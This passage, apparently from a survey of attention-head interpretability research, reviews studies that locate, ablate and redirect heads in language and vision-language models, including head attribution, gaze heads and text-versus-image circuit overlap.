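The recovered directions were tested by exchanging the parts of two keys that lie along them, leaving the rest of each key unchanged. Exchanging the parts for both properties moved all the attention from the correct vector to the other one. Exchanging the parts along random directions moved much less attention, except when the two properties took up nearly all of the key's dimensions, since almost any exchange then swaps the whole key.

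#### Categories and boxes in language models

They then studied the instruction-tuned models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The first prompts listed items from several categories and ended by asking for one category, such as fruit. In the three heads that attended most selectively to the right items, each of five categories (fruit, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank 1. One direction separated all the queries from all the keys, but apart from that, the queries and keys for each category were aligned. Swapping the five category directions between a fruit and an animal moved far more attention from one to the other than swapping five random directions did. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also use features that the method didn't capture.

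The other prompts put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the label by matching the object's place in the list, such as second, or its name. Lee and colleagues isolated place by comparing the right box with boxes elsewhere in the list, and name by changing the object in the question. The place part usually had rank 2 or 3, and the name part 9 or 10. Exchanging either part between two boxes moved some attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. They built the place directions from prompts that all asked about one object and tested them on questions about other objects, so those directions don't depend on a particular name.

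This is good causal evidence that these heads match a shared property. But the method defines a matching pair as one that shares a property, so it tests only for matches of that kind. To find a mode like the fish and the person, researchers would have to suspect it in advance and define the pairs accordingly. The evidence also covers only the interventions' effects on attention, not on the model's answers.

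#### Dividing a score

Because the score is linear in the query, one can divide it among features by dividing the query. Lee and colleagues first take out the part of q that lies along the place directions, then the part of what is left that lies along the name directions, and keep the remainder:

q · k = q(place) · k + q(name) · k + q(rest) · k

Suppose, hypothetically, that the correct box scores 2 for place, 3 for name and 1 for everything else, while its neighbour scores 1.5, 0 and 1. The totals are 6 and 2.5. The last component makes up a sixth of the correct box's score, but it doesn't affect which box gets more attention because it is the same for both. If the place and name directions overlap, whatever they share counts towards place, because the place component is separated out first.

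In Lee and colleagues' printed example, the head relied more on name than on place, though this may only be because there were more name directions. Dividing the score also revealed errors that could be hidden in the final attention weights: one wrong box got a positive score for place, and another got one for name. Some of the score remained unexplained.

### How rotary encoding changes the match

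Most image encoders add a vector for each location to the patches at the start, so the same matrix M applies to every pair of patches. Many language models, including Llama and Qwen, instead rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, a method called rotary encoding. With D for the distance between the two positions and R_D for the combined rotation, the score is

hₜᵀ (Qᵀ R_D K) hₚ

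QᵀK alone is therefore only the matrix for distance zero, where a token attends to itself.

If a query and a key are both (2, 0) and the rotation is 45 degrees per position, the score is 4 at distance zero, 2.8 at distance one, 0 at distance two and −4 at distance four, although neither token has changed. Real heads rotate many pairs of numbers at different speeds. The slowest pairs barely rotate, even across a long passage, so a match that uses them hardly depends on distance.

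Sanyal and colleagues explain that the rotation acts on queries and keys after Q and K have produced them, so it can't make the head read a feature of the stream that those matrices ignore. It changes only how strongly a query feature matches a key feature. When all tokens have the same value along a mode, the softmax would cancel that mode without rotation, but with rotation the mode can become a preference for certain distances. Value-output vectors don't rotate, as *RoVE* (2026) notes, so distance affects where an ordinary rotary head reads but not how it transforms what it reads.

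Bushnaq and colleagues found both kinds of match in their small model. The match varied greatly with distance for some pairs of query and key pieces and hardly at all for others. One query piece mattered on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%, so the two carry almost no information about which word is present. Their match was strongest at short distances, and removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across several heads. The same query piece also matched a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and some common words, mostly at longer distances. "Similarity" is a poor description of either match, because the query is nearly always the same.

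So for rotary models, the cosines of QᵀK would be an incomplete guide to whether heads match similar content. The fixed matrix can still help identify which features matter. Sanyal and colleagues used it to remove modes from Llama-2-7B. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to 5.58 when they removed modes from layers they had marked as redundant, and to 8.11 when they removed modes from four other layers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) rewrites the rotary score exactly with one matrix per head, while an earlier version of its method needed a matrix for each position.

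### Similar inputs and similar outputs

"Similarity" can also refer to how alike a head's outputs are. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) ran texts of 128 tokens through BERT and took the dot product between a head's outputs at every pair of positions. This gives each head a 128-by-128 table, the same shape as its table of attention weights, but a high value here means that the head produced similar vectors at two positions, which may not have attended to each other at all.

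In the earlier example, two positions that both read only from "brown" would get the same output from the head, even if one held a verb and the other a comma. This probably matters in BERT's last layers, where most heads attend to full stops and commas. Tokens that read from the same full stop will have similar outputs whatever words they are.

Halevi and colleagues found that output similarity changed with depth. High values were spread over the whole text in the first layer, lay mostly between neighbouring tokens in the middle layers, and tended to fall within sentences in the last. In the last layer, one head linked repeated words across the whole text, while the others mostly linked tokens a short distance apart. The links between repeated words could come from a query-key match between identical tokens or from value matrices that give identical tokens similar vectors. Separating these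 explanations would require holding the attention weights fixed while changing the values. The dot products are also not normalized for vector length, so a pair can score highly just because the head's output vectors are long at both positions.

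## Naming the main object in an image: ten vision-language models

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models "What is the main object in the image?" and told them to answer in one word. Unlike "What is the color of the dog?", this question doesn't name the object to look for. The researchers ranked every head by its influence on the answer.

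The ten models come from four families: LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT (7 and 13 billion parameters each), InternVL2.5 (1, 2, 4 and 8 billion) and Qwen2-VL (2 and 7 billion). The test images were 200 COCO photographs, each with a single main object that the models had named correctly.

### Why removing one head shows little

Kim and colleagues blocked only what text positions read from the image. In a chosen head, they mean-ablated the image's keys and values, replacing them with averages over 100 photographs, and left the text's unchanged.

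Blocking one head at a time had little effect. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

One possible reason is that many heads each contribute a little. Another is self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for a missing head. Heads like the copy-suppressing ones in GPT-2 small could cause self-repair, because they lower the logits of words that earlier heads promote. If one head adds 3 to the logit of "dog" and a later head cancels a third of that, removing the first head lowers the logit by 2 instead of 3, because the cancellation disappears too. Kim and colleagues suggest self-repair as an explanation but don't measure it.

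### Head attribution

Their alternative, head attribution, blocks many heads at once and works out each head's share from the results. For each picture it has four steps:

1. Block a random 75% of the heads and record the answer's logit, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.
2. Rescale the result so that it is 0 when every head is blocked and 1 when none is.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with different random sets.
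4. Use 80% of the runs to fit a linear regression that predicts the logit from which heads were working, and keep the rest to test the fit.

The regression has the form

π(x) ≈ b + Σₙ θₙ xₙ

where π(x) is the rescaled logit, b is a constant, and xₙ is 1 if head n was working and 0 if it was blocked. The coefficient θₙ is the head's estimated influence. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the regression from fitting noise, which matters because LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 of them. One picture takes about 0.81 hours on a single graphics processor, so 200 pictures take about 160 hours.

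This method finds heads that single ablation misses. For example, suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "dog", so the logit is 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. Blocking one head doesn't change the logit, so single ablation gives both a score of 0. In the random runs, each head works 25% of the time. Switching on either head changes the logit only when the other is blocked, which happens in 75% of runs, so each head's coefficient is 0.75 without the penalty.

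The coefficients therefore describe a model that has lost three quarters of its heads, and a backup head can score highly even if the intact model doesn't need it. A good fit also doesn't prove that the heads' effects are additive. In the example, the regression explains 86% of the variance (R²), even though it predicts a logit of 1.56 instead of the true value of 1 when both heads work. With three interchangeable heads, it would explain 73%.

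Kim and colleagues report R² values of 0.77 to 0.92, and correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 between predicted and actual logits. The smallest model had the best fit in all four families. R² fell from 0.92 in the smallest InternVL2.5 model to 0.77 in the largest, and from 0.90 to 0.82 between the smaller and larger Qwen2-VL models. More redundancy in larger models could produce this pattern.

#### How many heads are enough

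To test the rankings, Kim and colleagues blocked every head, then switched heads back on, starting with the highest coefficient. They call the resulting logit the faithfulness of the chosen set, and they counted how many heads it took to pass 0.8. To measure completeness, they blocked the top heads, left the others on, and counted how many they had to block before the logit fell below 0.2. In the example with two interchangeable heads, switching on one is enough for faithfulness, but completeness requires blocking both.

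On both tests and at every threshold tried, head attribution needed fewer heads than a random order, a ranking by attention to the image, or a ranking by single ablation. Part of this advantage is built in, because the method's regression was fitted to the same picture and the same kind of blocking used in the test.

Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap widened with model size. A small set of heads can supply most of the answer, but other heads can still supply much of it when that set is missing. Larger models also have more heads in total (1,600 in LLaVA-1.5-13B), so the gap would widen somewhat even if the share of redundant heads stayed the same.

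### What the influential heads write

The influential heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for nearly every picture and others for only a few. The models relied on similar heads for pictures of the same object, even when its size and position differed, and for pictures of related objects. The pattern also held across photographs, sketches and clip art.

Vocabulary projection gives some idea of what these heads contribute. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 5 in layer 20 projects to "dog" for a picture of a dog, and to "bread" and "cookies" for a doughnut. Head 29 in layer 14 is among the top five for a dog, a boat and a doughnut, but projects to broader words, such as "Safari" and "species" for the dog, "fish" and "marine" for the boat, and "chef" and "Toast" for the doughnut. Another of the top five heads for the dog projects to word fragments such as "oga" and "heits". Ranking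 heads by log-probability increase would probably miss this one, although blocking it affects the answer.

These projections fit the idea that value-output matrices extract an attribute, here the kind of object. The coefficients can't separate the effect of a head's query-key matrices from that of its value-output matrices, because each intervention replaced keys and values together.

Rewording the question hardly changed the coefficients. For nine other wordings, the cosine similarity with the original coefficients was between 0.91 and 0.97. However, all ten wordings were versions of the same question. When Kadir and Sonntag changed the type of question, nearly half of their top 100 heads changed.

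Almost none of the image information went to the words of the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letting only the last position and parts of the marker that opens the model's turn read from the image preserved 97.7% of the logit that the influential heads had produced. In the other models, the figure was 82–99%. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, by contrast, the model finds the right panel through attention from the word "star" to the image. This difference makes sense because "main object" doesn't name anything to match.

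### Does attention to the image predict influence?

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's coefficient and its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attend strongly to the image but have almost no influence. Kim and colleagues suspect that early heads, which combine neighbouring words in text, add little to an image that the encoder has already processed. Similarly, *CLAIM* (2025) reports that the last position attends to the image most strongly in layers 0 and 1, but the heads that carry cross-modal information are mainly in layers 10 to 17.

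This is good evidence against one measure of attention, but not all. Kim and colleagues averaged each head's attention over about twenty text positions, of which only three or so matter for the answer. A head that attends to the image only from the last position would get a low average even if it was very useful.

They found that attention predicted the influence of individual patches better than that of heads. They ran the regression again with patches in place of heads, then compared each patch's coefficient with the attention it received, this time giving more weight to the influential heads and text positions. The correlation in LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.70, so attention is a fair guide to which patches matter if one already knows which heads matter. Some patches still received a lot of attention without affecting the answer, perhaps because they act as attention sinks or hold details that don't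 help name the object. A few influential patches lay in the background, where the encoder may store information about the whole picture.

#### Visual heads

Other researchers have selected "visual heads" by attention and found that removing them greatly harms performance. The scores they used to select these heads measure more than the total amount of attention.

Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, studied nine versions of LLaVA. They first measured the attention from the answer position to the image, but the patterns they saw on counting questions didn't hold on other benchmarks. They therefore added a measure of concentration, which is 1 when all the attention goes to one token and 0 when it is spread evenly. Their score also gives extra weight to concentration in early layers.

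Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, also looked for heads with high attention to the image and low spread within it. They reason that a head can attend to the whole picture without focusing on the part the question is about. In their data from five models, attention and spread rose together, with correlations above 0.9, so selecting heads by the amount of attention alone would tend to pick the least focused ones. The heads that concentrated on the relevant region were exceptions to this trend.

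In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured each head's attention from the question to the passage or image that contains the answer. To remove attention that doesn't depend on the question, they subtracted the attention that the same passage or image received when they replaced the question with "N/A". In six models, 4.4–10.2% of heads accounted for half of the total positive score.

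All three studies compared the chosen heads with random ones:

| Study and model | Heads removed or blocked | Test | Points lost, chosen heads | Points lost, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 in the first third of layers | MMBench | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| Peng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5 of 16 in each layer | TextVQA | 63.3 | 4.3 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | Top heads from four search tasks | SlideVQA | 62.3 | 18.6 |

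The heads chosen by the attention scores clearly matter. It is less clear that including concentration in the scores improves the selection, because Peng and colleagues didn't block an equal number of heads chosen by the amount of attention alone for comparison. They also blocked nearly a third of the model's heads. Strengthening the chosen heads' attention to the relevant region raised accuracy in ten of twelve comparisons, usually by two points or less, and lowered it in the other two.

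In a more specific test, Li and colleagues blocked only the paths from the evidence to the question and the answer, leaving the rest of each head intact. Performance still fell substantially, so the drop comes at least partly from losing the evidence.

The results of Bi and colleagues seem to contradict Kim and colleagues on early layers. Removing the 20 highest-scoring heads in the first third of the layers lowered the performance of two LLaVA models on three benchmarks by 20–30 points, compared with 10–15 for the middle third and at most 7 for the last. The exact sizes are uncertain because two of their tables list drops of 29.7 and 41.5 points for what appears to be the same test. But removing random early heads lowered performance by only 2–4 points, so the high-scoring early heads must do something important.

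Unlike Kim and colleagues' intervention, removing a head also stops image positions from attending to each other and text positions from attending to other text. Early heads could therefore be essential for processing the image or the prompt without passing image information to the answer. Blocking only attention from text to image in the same 20 heads would test this.

### Gaze heads

A head's attention can also be scored by whether it moves when the question changes. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this with comic strips of six panels. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in each panel in turn, and measured how much attention each head gave that panel from the end of the prompt. A head's gaze score is this attention averaged over the six questions and 500 strips:

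G = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

where Aₖₖ is the attention to panel k when the question is about panel k. A head that gives half its attention to the right panel every time scores 0.5. One that always gives half to panel 1 and ignores the others scores 0.08. A head that barely attends to the image gets a low score even if it follows the question perfectly.

Most of the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, were in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a whole strip, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

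#### Redirecting attention

Gandikota and Bau tested whether this attention controls the description by raising the 100 heads' match scores for one panel and lowering them for the other five. They then asked about the main event in the strip, without mentioning a panel. The answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, as judged by another language model, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Redirecting 100 random heads gave 14.6%, and redirecting every head produced nonsense. Redirecting only the top five gaze heads gave 36%.

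Gandikota and Bau could also use the heads to change which panel the model described partway through its output. When they switched the target panel every 50 tokens, the order of the descriptions closely followed their schedule (a rank correlation of 0.87). The model still numbered its descriptions "1, 2, 3" while describing whichever panel the heads were directed to.

On ordinary COCO photographs, directing the same heads to an object's location made the model name that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads. The rate was 61.7% for small objects.

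This is strong causal evidence that where certain heads attend can determine what the model describes. It supports the query-key half of Yu and Ananiadou's account, since the intervention changes only match scores. The evidence doesn't show that the model always depends on these heads, because other routes can carry the same information when one is blocked.

The way attention is scored makes a large difference. Gandikota and Bau tried the same intervention on heads chosen by two earlier methods, which score the amount or concentration of a head's attention in a single run. Those heads redirected answers less reliably than the ones Gandikota and Bau had chosen with their own method. Only 13 heads were in the top 100 of all three rankings.

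Selecting heads by patching gave a smaller and more effective set than selecting them by gaze score. On the letter-reading task of *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, patching the queries of the 100 gaze heads moved the answer to the intended panel in 64.2% of cases, and patching their image values had the intended effect in 50.0%. For the paper's own 32 heads, selected by patching, the figures were 74.0% and 93.7%. The 100 gaze heads included 23 of these 32, so the gaze score identified most of the important heads, but also many that are unnecessary for this task. The comparison favours the 32 because they were selected on this task, and a search using shapes or drawings instead of letters found partly different heads.

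#### Models where it fails

Gandikota and Bau repeated the procedure on other models, using the number of heads that worked best in each:

| Model | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

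The paper proposes that gaze heads form only when developers train the image encoder together with the language model, and it describes the LLaVA models and Bunny as having frozen encoders. Ovis1.5 and Bunny use the same encoder, which developers trained further only for Ovis1.5. But the two models also differ in size and language backbone, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training the encoder.

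LLaVA-NeXT may be a counterexample, because Bi and colleagues list it (as LLaVA-1.6) as a model in which every part is trainable. Image resolution could also explain LLaVA-1.5's result, since the model divides an image into 576 patches, with at most 96 for each panel of a strip.

Kim and colleagues found consistent influential heads in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT when the question was about the main object, so a weak result here also doesn't mean that LLaVA lacks such heads. Gaze heads have to meet a stricter requirement, because they must follow a question from one region of the image to another.

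### What the language backbone contributes

Influential heads were in similar places in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which use the same language backbone. Kim and colleagues suggest that the backbone partly determines the heads' roles before the model learns to use images. They base this on comparing plots by eye. Both models also use CLIP as their image encoder, so the similarity could come from the backbone or the encoder.

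Bi and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the attention patterns of models in the same family, and below 0.1 between models in different families. The correlation within families has the same limitation, and the low correlation between families is only weak evidence that they work differently, since unrelated backbones could have equivalent heads in different places.

Models that share a backbone but not an encoder provide better evidence. Park and colleagues found that such models share most of the heads that attend to the right photograph, just as Vicuna and LLaVA share most of their top heads for colour. When used alone to choose among ten photographs, head 10 in layer 21 was right 79–84% of the time across their four models, compared with 57% for CLIP and 75% for a specialised retrieval model. This head is in the same position in the 4B and 8B versions, although they have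 different backbones. Gao and Gao also found matching head positions in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on a text task.

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between Qwen3-VL-8B and the text-only Qwen3-8B. Of the 58 heads that best located text evidence in the vision-language model, 46 were also among the top 58 in the text-only model. Two random sets of that size would share about three heads. So most of the heads that best located text before visual training still did afterward. The result covers only heads that locate text, because a text-only model can't attend to images.

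#### Heads that resemble a vision encoder before training

Caffagni, Compagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Heads*, used captions to compare text-only models with images. They ran 1,000 images through the vision encoder DINOv2 and the images' detailed captions through a language model. For each image-caption pair, they listed the caption's nearest neighbours according to one head's output and the image's nearest neighbours according to DINOv2. The head's alignment is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If four of a pair's ten nearest captions belong to its ten nearest images, that pair scores 0.4.

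Every text-only model tested had some heads whose alignment was far higher than that of any whole layer. A head can therefore group descriptions much as a vision encoder groups pictures, even in a model that has never processed an image. This makes Kim and colleagues' explanation more plausible, because the connector could feed image vectors into heads that already separate dogs from boats.

It doesn't confirm the explanation, because a well-aligned head, even one that sorts captions perfectly, could have no effect on the answer. Caffagni and colleagues also trained vision-language models on Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, so one could test whether the heads that align best in Vicuna have the largest coefficients in LLaVA-1.5.

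Their training experiments suggest that the backbone only partly determines a head's role. While teaching models to use images, they added an objective that pushed five heads towards DINOv2's neighbours. Choosing the five least aligned heads worked best. With Qwen2.5-3B as the backbone, this raised the average score on vision-centred benchmarks from 50.5 to 52.9. Choosing the five most aligned heads gave 50.2, and choosing five at random gave 49.7. The least aligned heads became much more aligned, while the most aligned ones stayed about the same.

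## The same question asked in text and in an image

If a language backbone's heads keep their roles when the model learns to use images, the model should need the same heads to answer a question whether the facts come from a sentence or a picture. In LLaVA, eight of the top ten heads for colour questions were the same for text and images. Studies of other tasks and models have found overlaps from almost none to about as high as LLaVA's.

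### Five tasks in two forms

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, built five tasks that a model can do from either text or an image:

| Task | Text version | Image version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven words, such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" | A picture of the objects |
| Arithmetic | A typed sum | The sum printed on a white background |
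| Order of colours | A description of four coloured objects in a row | A computer-drawn scene with four objects |
| Fact recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph of the person or landmark |
| Sentiment | The start of a description of a scene | A picture generated from the description |

The question is nearly the same in the text and image versions, for example "What sport does this athlete play?" The image version excludes photographs that give the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

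The study tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B to explain why vision-language models usually do better with text than with images. Qwen2-VL-7B, for instance, got 99.2% of the sums right when they were given as text but only 67.6% when they were shown in an image.

For each task and modality, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can do most of the task without the rest of the model. The components were attention heads and single neurons in the feed-forward layers. They counted each component separately at each position, so a head could belong to the circuit at the last position but not at the question.

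#### Attribution patching

Ordinary patching would need a separate run for every component at every position. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects together. If a is the component's output on the original prompt, a′ its output on a prompt with a different answer, and g the rate at which the logit difference between the two answers changes with the output, the estimated effect is

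E = |(a′ − a) · g|

The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes at a constant rate as the head's output changes, and it can be badly wrong if the rate isn't constant. Suppose the logit difference equals a head's output up to 2 and then stays at 2, and the head's output is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. Patching the head would lower the logit difference from 2 to 0. But the gradient at an output of 4 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

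Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging g over several inputs between the two prompts. Nikankin and colleagues blended the prompts' input vectors in five steps, ending at the original. If the head's output changes in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the others, so it averages 0.4. The estimate is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, much closer to the true effect of 2.

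Unlike log-probability increase, this score includes effects that pass through later components. The score is an absolute value, so a head that opposes the right answer can rank as high as one that supports it. It estimates the effect of changing one component at a time, so it can miss the backup heads that head attribution is designed to find.

#### The smallest sufficient circuit

To choose a circuit, the researchers kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the outputs of all the others with those from a prompt with a different answer. Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that remains after this replacement, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in head attribution. They chose the smallest circuit whose faithfulness was above 0.8 on prompts they had not used for scoring.

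The text circuits contained 1–20% of the model's components and the image circuits 3–20%. The image circuit was larger in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. An image takes up more positions than a short text, so covering it requires more components when each position counts separately.

### How much the circuits overlap

Large circuits share some components by chance. Nikankin and colleagues therefore measured the IoU of random circuits of the same sizes, R, and reported

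normalised overlap = (IoU − R) / (1 − R)

A score of 0 means the overlap is what chance would give, and 1 means the circuits are identical. For example, an IoU of 0.28 and an R of 0.10 give a normalised overlap of 0.20.

The text and image circuits overlapped by 18% on average across all models and tasks, but the overlap depended on position. It was close to zero at the data positions, which hold the text or image that the question is about, 12% at the question's words, and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer. No word corresponds to a particular patch, so the comparison at the data positions was based only on which heads and neurons were in the circuits. The near-zero overlap there is therefore not just a result of text and patches being in different places.

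Each percentage is the average of two IoUs, one for heads and one for neurons, so it doesn't give the overlap for heads alone. The researchers calculated the two separately because a model has far more neurons than heads. The 38% could mean 38% for both, or something like 70% for heads and 6% for neurons.

The difference in circuit size also limits the score. For fact recall in Qwen2-VL, the text circuit contains 2% of components and the image circuit 8%, so their IoU can't exceed 0.25 even if the image circuit includes the whole text circuit. The normalisation doesn't correct for this. The limit may matter less at the question and the last position if most of the extra components are at the image patches.

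### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Two circuits with few components in common could still perform the same function. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues ran text prompts through the text circuit after replacing its components at the question positions with those from the image circuit. They made the reverse swap for image prompts, then repeated the exchange for the data positions and the last position.

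Swapping the components at the question or the last position had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping those at the data positions reduced it as much as using random components there. So when the facts are given as text, the components chosen for images can still process the question and produce the answer, but they can't process the facts.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components perform equivalent functions in the two modalities. But the components shared by both circuits could also explain part of the result. If the shared 38% at the last position account for most of the performance, exchanging the rest would reduce it only slightly. Removing the shared components before the exchange would test this. Either way, the result shows that low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that text and images need different mechanisms at those positions.

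Models process images and text differently at the data positions. Image vectors slowly become more similar to the vectors of a matching text as they pass through the layers, but by then later positions have already taken information from them. Nikankin and colleagues copied the image vectors from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model from there. This raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average and closed about a third of the gap with text. They chose the best pair of layers for each model and task, which can inflate the gain. But the same procedure gave smaller gains on text prompts than on images in about 79% of cases, so the extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

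### Heads that find evidence in a document

Heads can also be ranked by how well they find the evidence for an answer. In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) used such rankings to build a tool that identifies which passage or picture in a long document supports an answer. They scored all 1,536 heads of Qwen3-VL-30B on 90 questions, of which 30 had their evidence in text, 30 in an image, and 30 in both.

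They compared two scores. Both use attention from the words of the question and answer, and both give less weight to heads that spread their attention evenly. The plain attention score compares a head's average attention to each evidence token with its average attention to the document's other tokens. The replacement score is how much attention falls when unrelated material of the same size from another document replaces the evidence.

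A head might always give half its attention to the first picture in a document, whatever the picture shows. If that picture is the evidence, the head gets a high attention score but a replacement score of 0. A head whose attention falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the picture is replaced has a replacement score of 0.4, before the adjustment for spread.

Tran and colleagues call the second method causal mediation analysis, but they intervene on the document and measure attention. A high score therefore shows that a head responds to the content of the evidence, but not that the answer depends on the head.

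#### Different heads at the top

With the replacement score, the top four heads for text and the top four for images had only one in common, an IoU of 0.143. The IoU rose to 0.379 for larger sets, so each set shared 55% of its heads with the other. Tran and colleagues conclude that text and images share many retrieval heads (heads that find the relevant part of the input), but that the highest-ranked ones are specific to one modality.

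Plain attention gave the opposite trend, with the IoU falling from 0.333 (two shared heads out of four) to 0.212 as the sets grew. The replacement score is probably better for identifying which heads find images. With eight heads chosen by that score, the tool's F1 for finding the right image was 0.776, compared with 0.712 for eight heads chosen by plain attention. For text, the two sets of heads did equally well.

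The main image heads were in layers 22 to 36 of the model's 48, while the text heads were spread over early and late layers. Nikankin and colleagues' results suggest that image vectors need more layers to reach a form the backbone's heads can use, which could explain the difference, but neither study tested this connection.

Tran and colleagues found similar patterns in InternVL3.5-30B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Gemma-4-26B. The top four text heads and top four image heads had an IoU of at most 0.33, while the top 50 of each had an IoU of 0.61–0.72, or 38 to 42 shared heads. The top 20 image heads began about a third of the way through each model, while some of the top text heads were in earlier layers.

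The result for Gemma-4 is less impressive than it looks, because only five of the model's layers use full attention, and those layers have 80 heads in total. If the top 50 heads for each modality all come from those 80, two sets of 50 chosen at random from them would share about 31 heads.

#### A conflicting result

Park and colleagues compared heads that find a photograph with heads that find a number hidden in text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the highest-ranked heads for the two tasks were different. The strongest photograph heads were in layers 19 to 23, and the top ten text heads were in layers 23 to 32. Tran and colleagues found the opposite order.

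The two tests also differed in target size, scoring rule, task format and the position attention came from. Park and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as only suggestive. Tran and colleagues used the same score for text and images, but their text and image questions asked about different facts. Neither study isolates the effect of modality, so it is unclear whether image heads generally lie deeper than text heads.

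### Keeping the content the same

Li and colleagues came closer to isolating modality by giving models the same sentence as ordinary text and as a picture of text. Across six vision-language models, the top 5% of heads for finding the sentence as text and the top 5% for finding it as an image overlapped by 79% on average. The overlap was only 51% between the heads for finding text in an image and those for finding a picture inside a larger image. Which heads ranked highest therefore depended a lot on the content, even when both kinds were shown as images.

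When the document grew from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, only 71% of the top text heads and 60% of the top image heads stayed the same. Lengthening the document changed the list of text heads more than turning the sentence into a picture did.

In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that process sound as well as images. They put a six-digit number into a video, either as speech or as a one-second banner, and kept the video, question and answer the same. In eight models, 69–83% of the top 5% of heads were the same for both versions, whereas random sets would have shared fewer than three heads. The overlap was smaller between heads that find spoken digits and heads that find natural images.

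Wang and colleagues conclude that what a model has to find matters more than the modality. Their main comparison supports this for digits, but a number on a screen is already text, so the comparison doesn't show that a model would use the same heads for a photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog.

The shared heads matter beyond this task. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 14 heads were in the top 20 for both speech and the banner. Removing them lowered the score on a visual mathematics test by 22.3 points more than removing random heads from the same layers. For 14 heads chosen for finding natural images, the difference was 2.5 points.

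### Heads that favour the picture or the caption

A model can also receive text and an image that contradict each other. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked the model either what was in the image or what the caption said.

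They then multiplied the output of each head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the last position by numbers from −10 to 10, one head at a time, and recorded how the answers changed. Some heads promoted the picture's answer whatever the question asked, and others always promoted the caption's. A third type, which they call router heads, promoted the answer from whichever source the question asked about.

The researchers found these heads using photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection of pictures with labelled objects, and also tested them on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. These are the accuracies after multiplying one head's output by 10:

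| Head | VOC, asked about image | VOC, asked about caption | CIFAR-10, asked about image | CIFAR-10, asked about caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| Image head (layer 19, head 26) | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| Caption head (layer 13, head 26) | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 99.3% |
| Router head (layer 11, head 14) | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% | 98.1% |

The image and caption heads had the same effects on three further datasets, so their roles aren't specific to the pictures used to find them. The router head was less reliable, lowering accuracy for captions by 4.9 points on questions about the colours of birds.

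Multiplying a head's output by 10 takes it far outside its normal range, so the experiment shows how these heads can affect the answer, not how much they normally contribute. It also doesn't show whether an image head is specific to images because of where it attends or because of what it copies. Such a head might be able to copy any object or animal from either text or an image, but always attend to the image. Its query-key matrices would then make it specific to images, while its value-output matrices would work equally well on text.

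#### Two ways to rank the same heads

Hua and colleagues ranked the heads of each type by how strongly the answers shifted as the multiplier changed, and separately by how much the best multiplier raised accuracy over the unchanged model. The two rankings don't fully match. Among the heads that promote the picture, head 7 in layer 12 had an especially clear trend, while head 26 in layer 19 gave a large improvement. Hua and colleagues don't report how many heads the rankings share.

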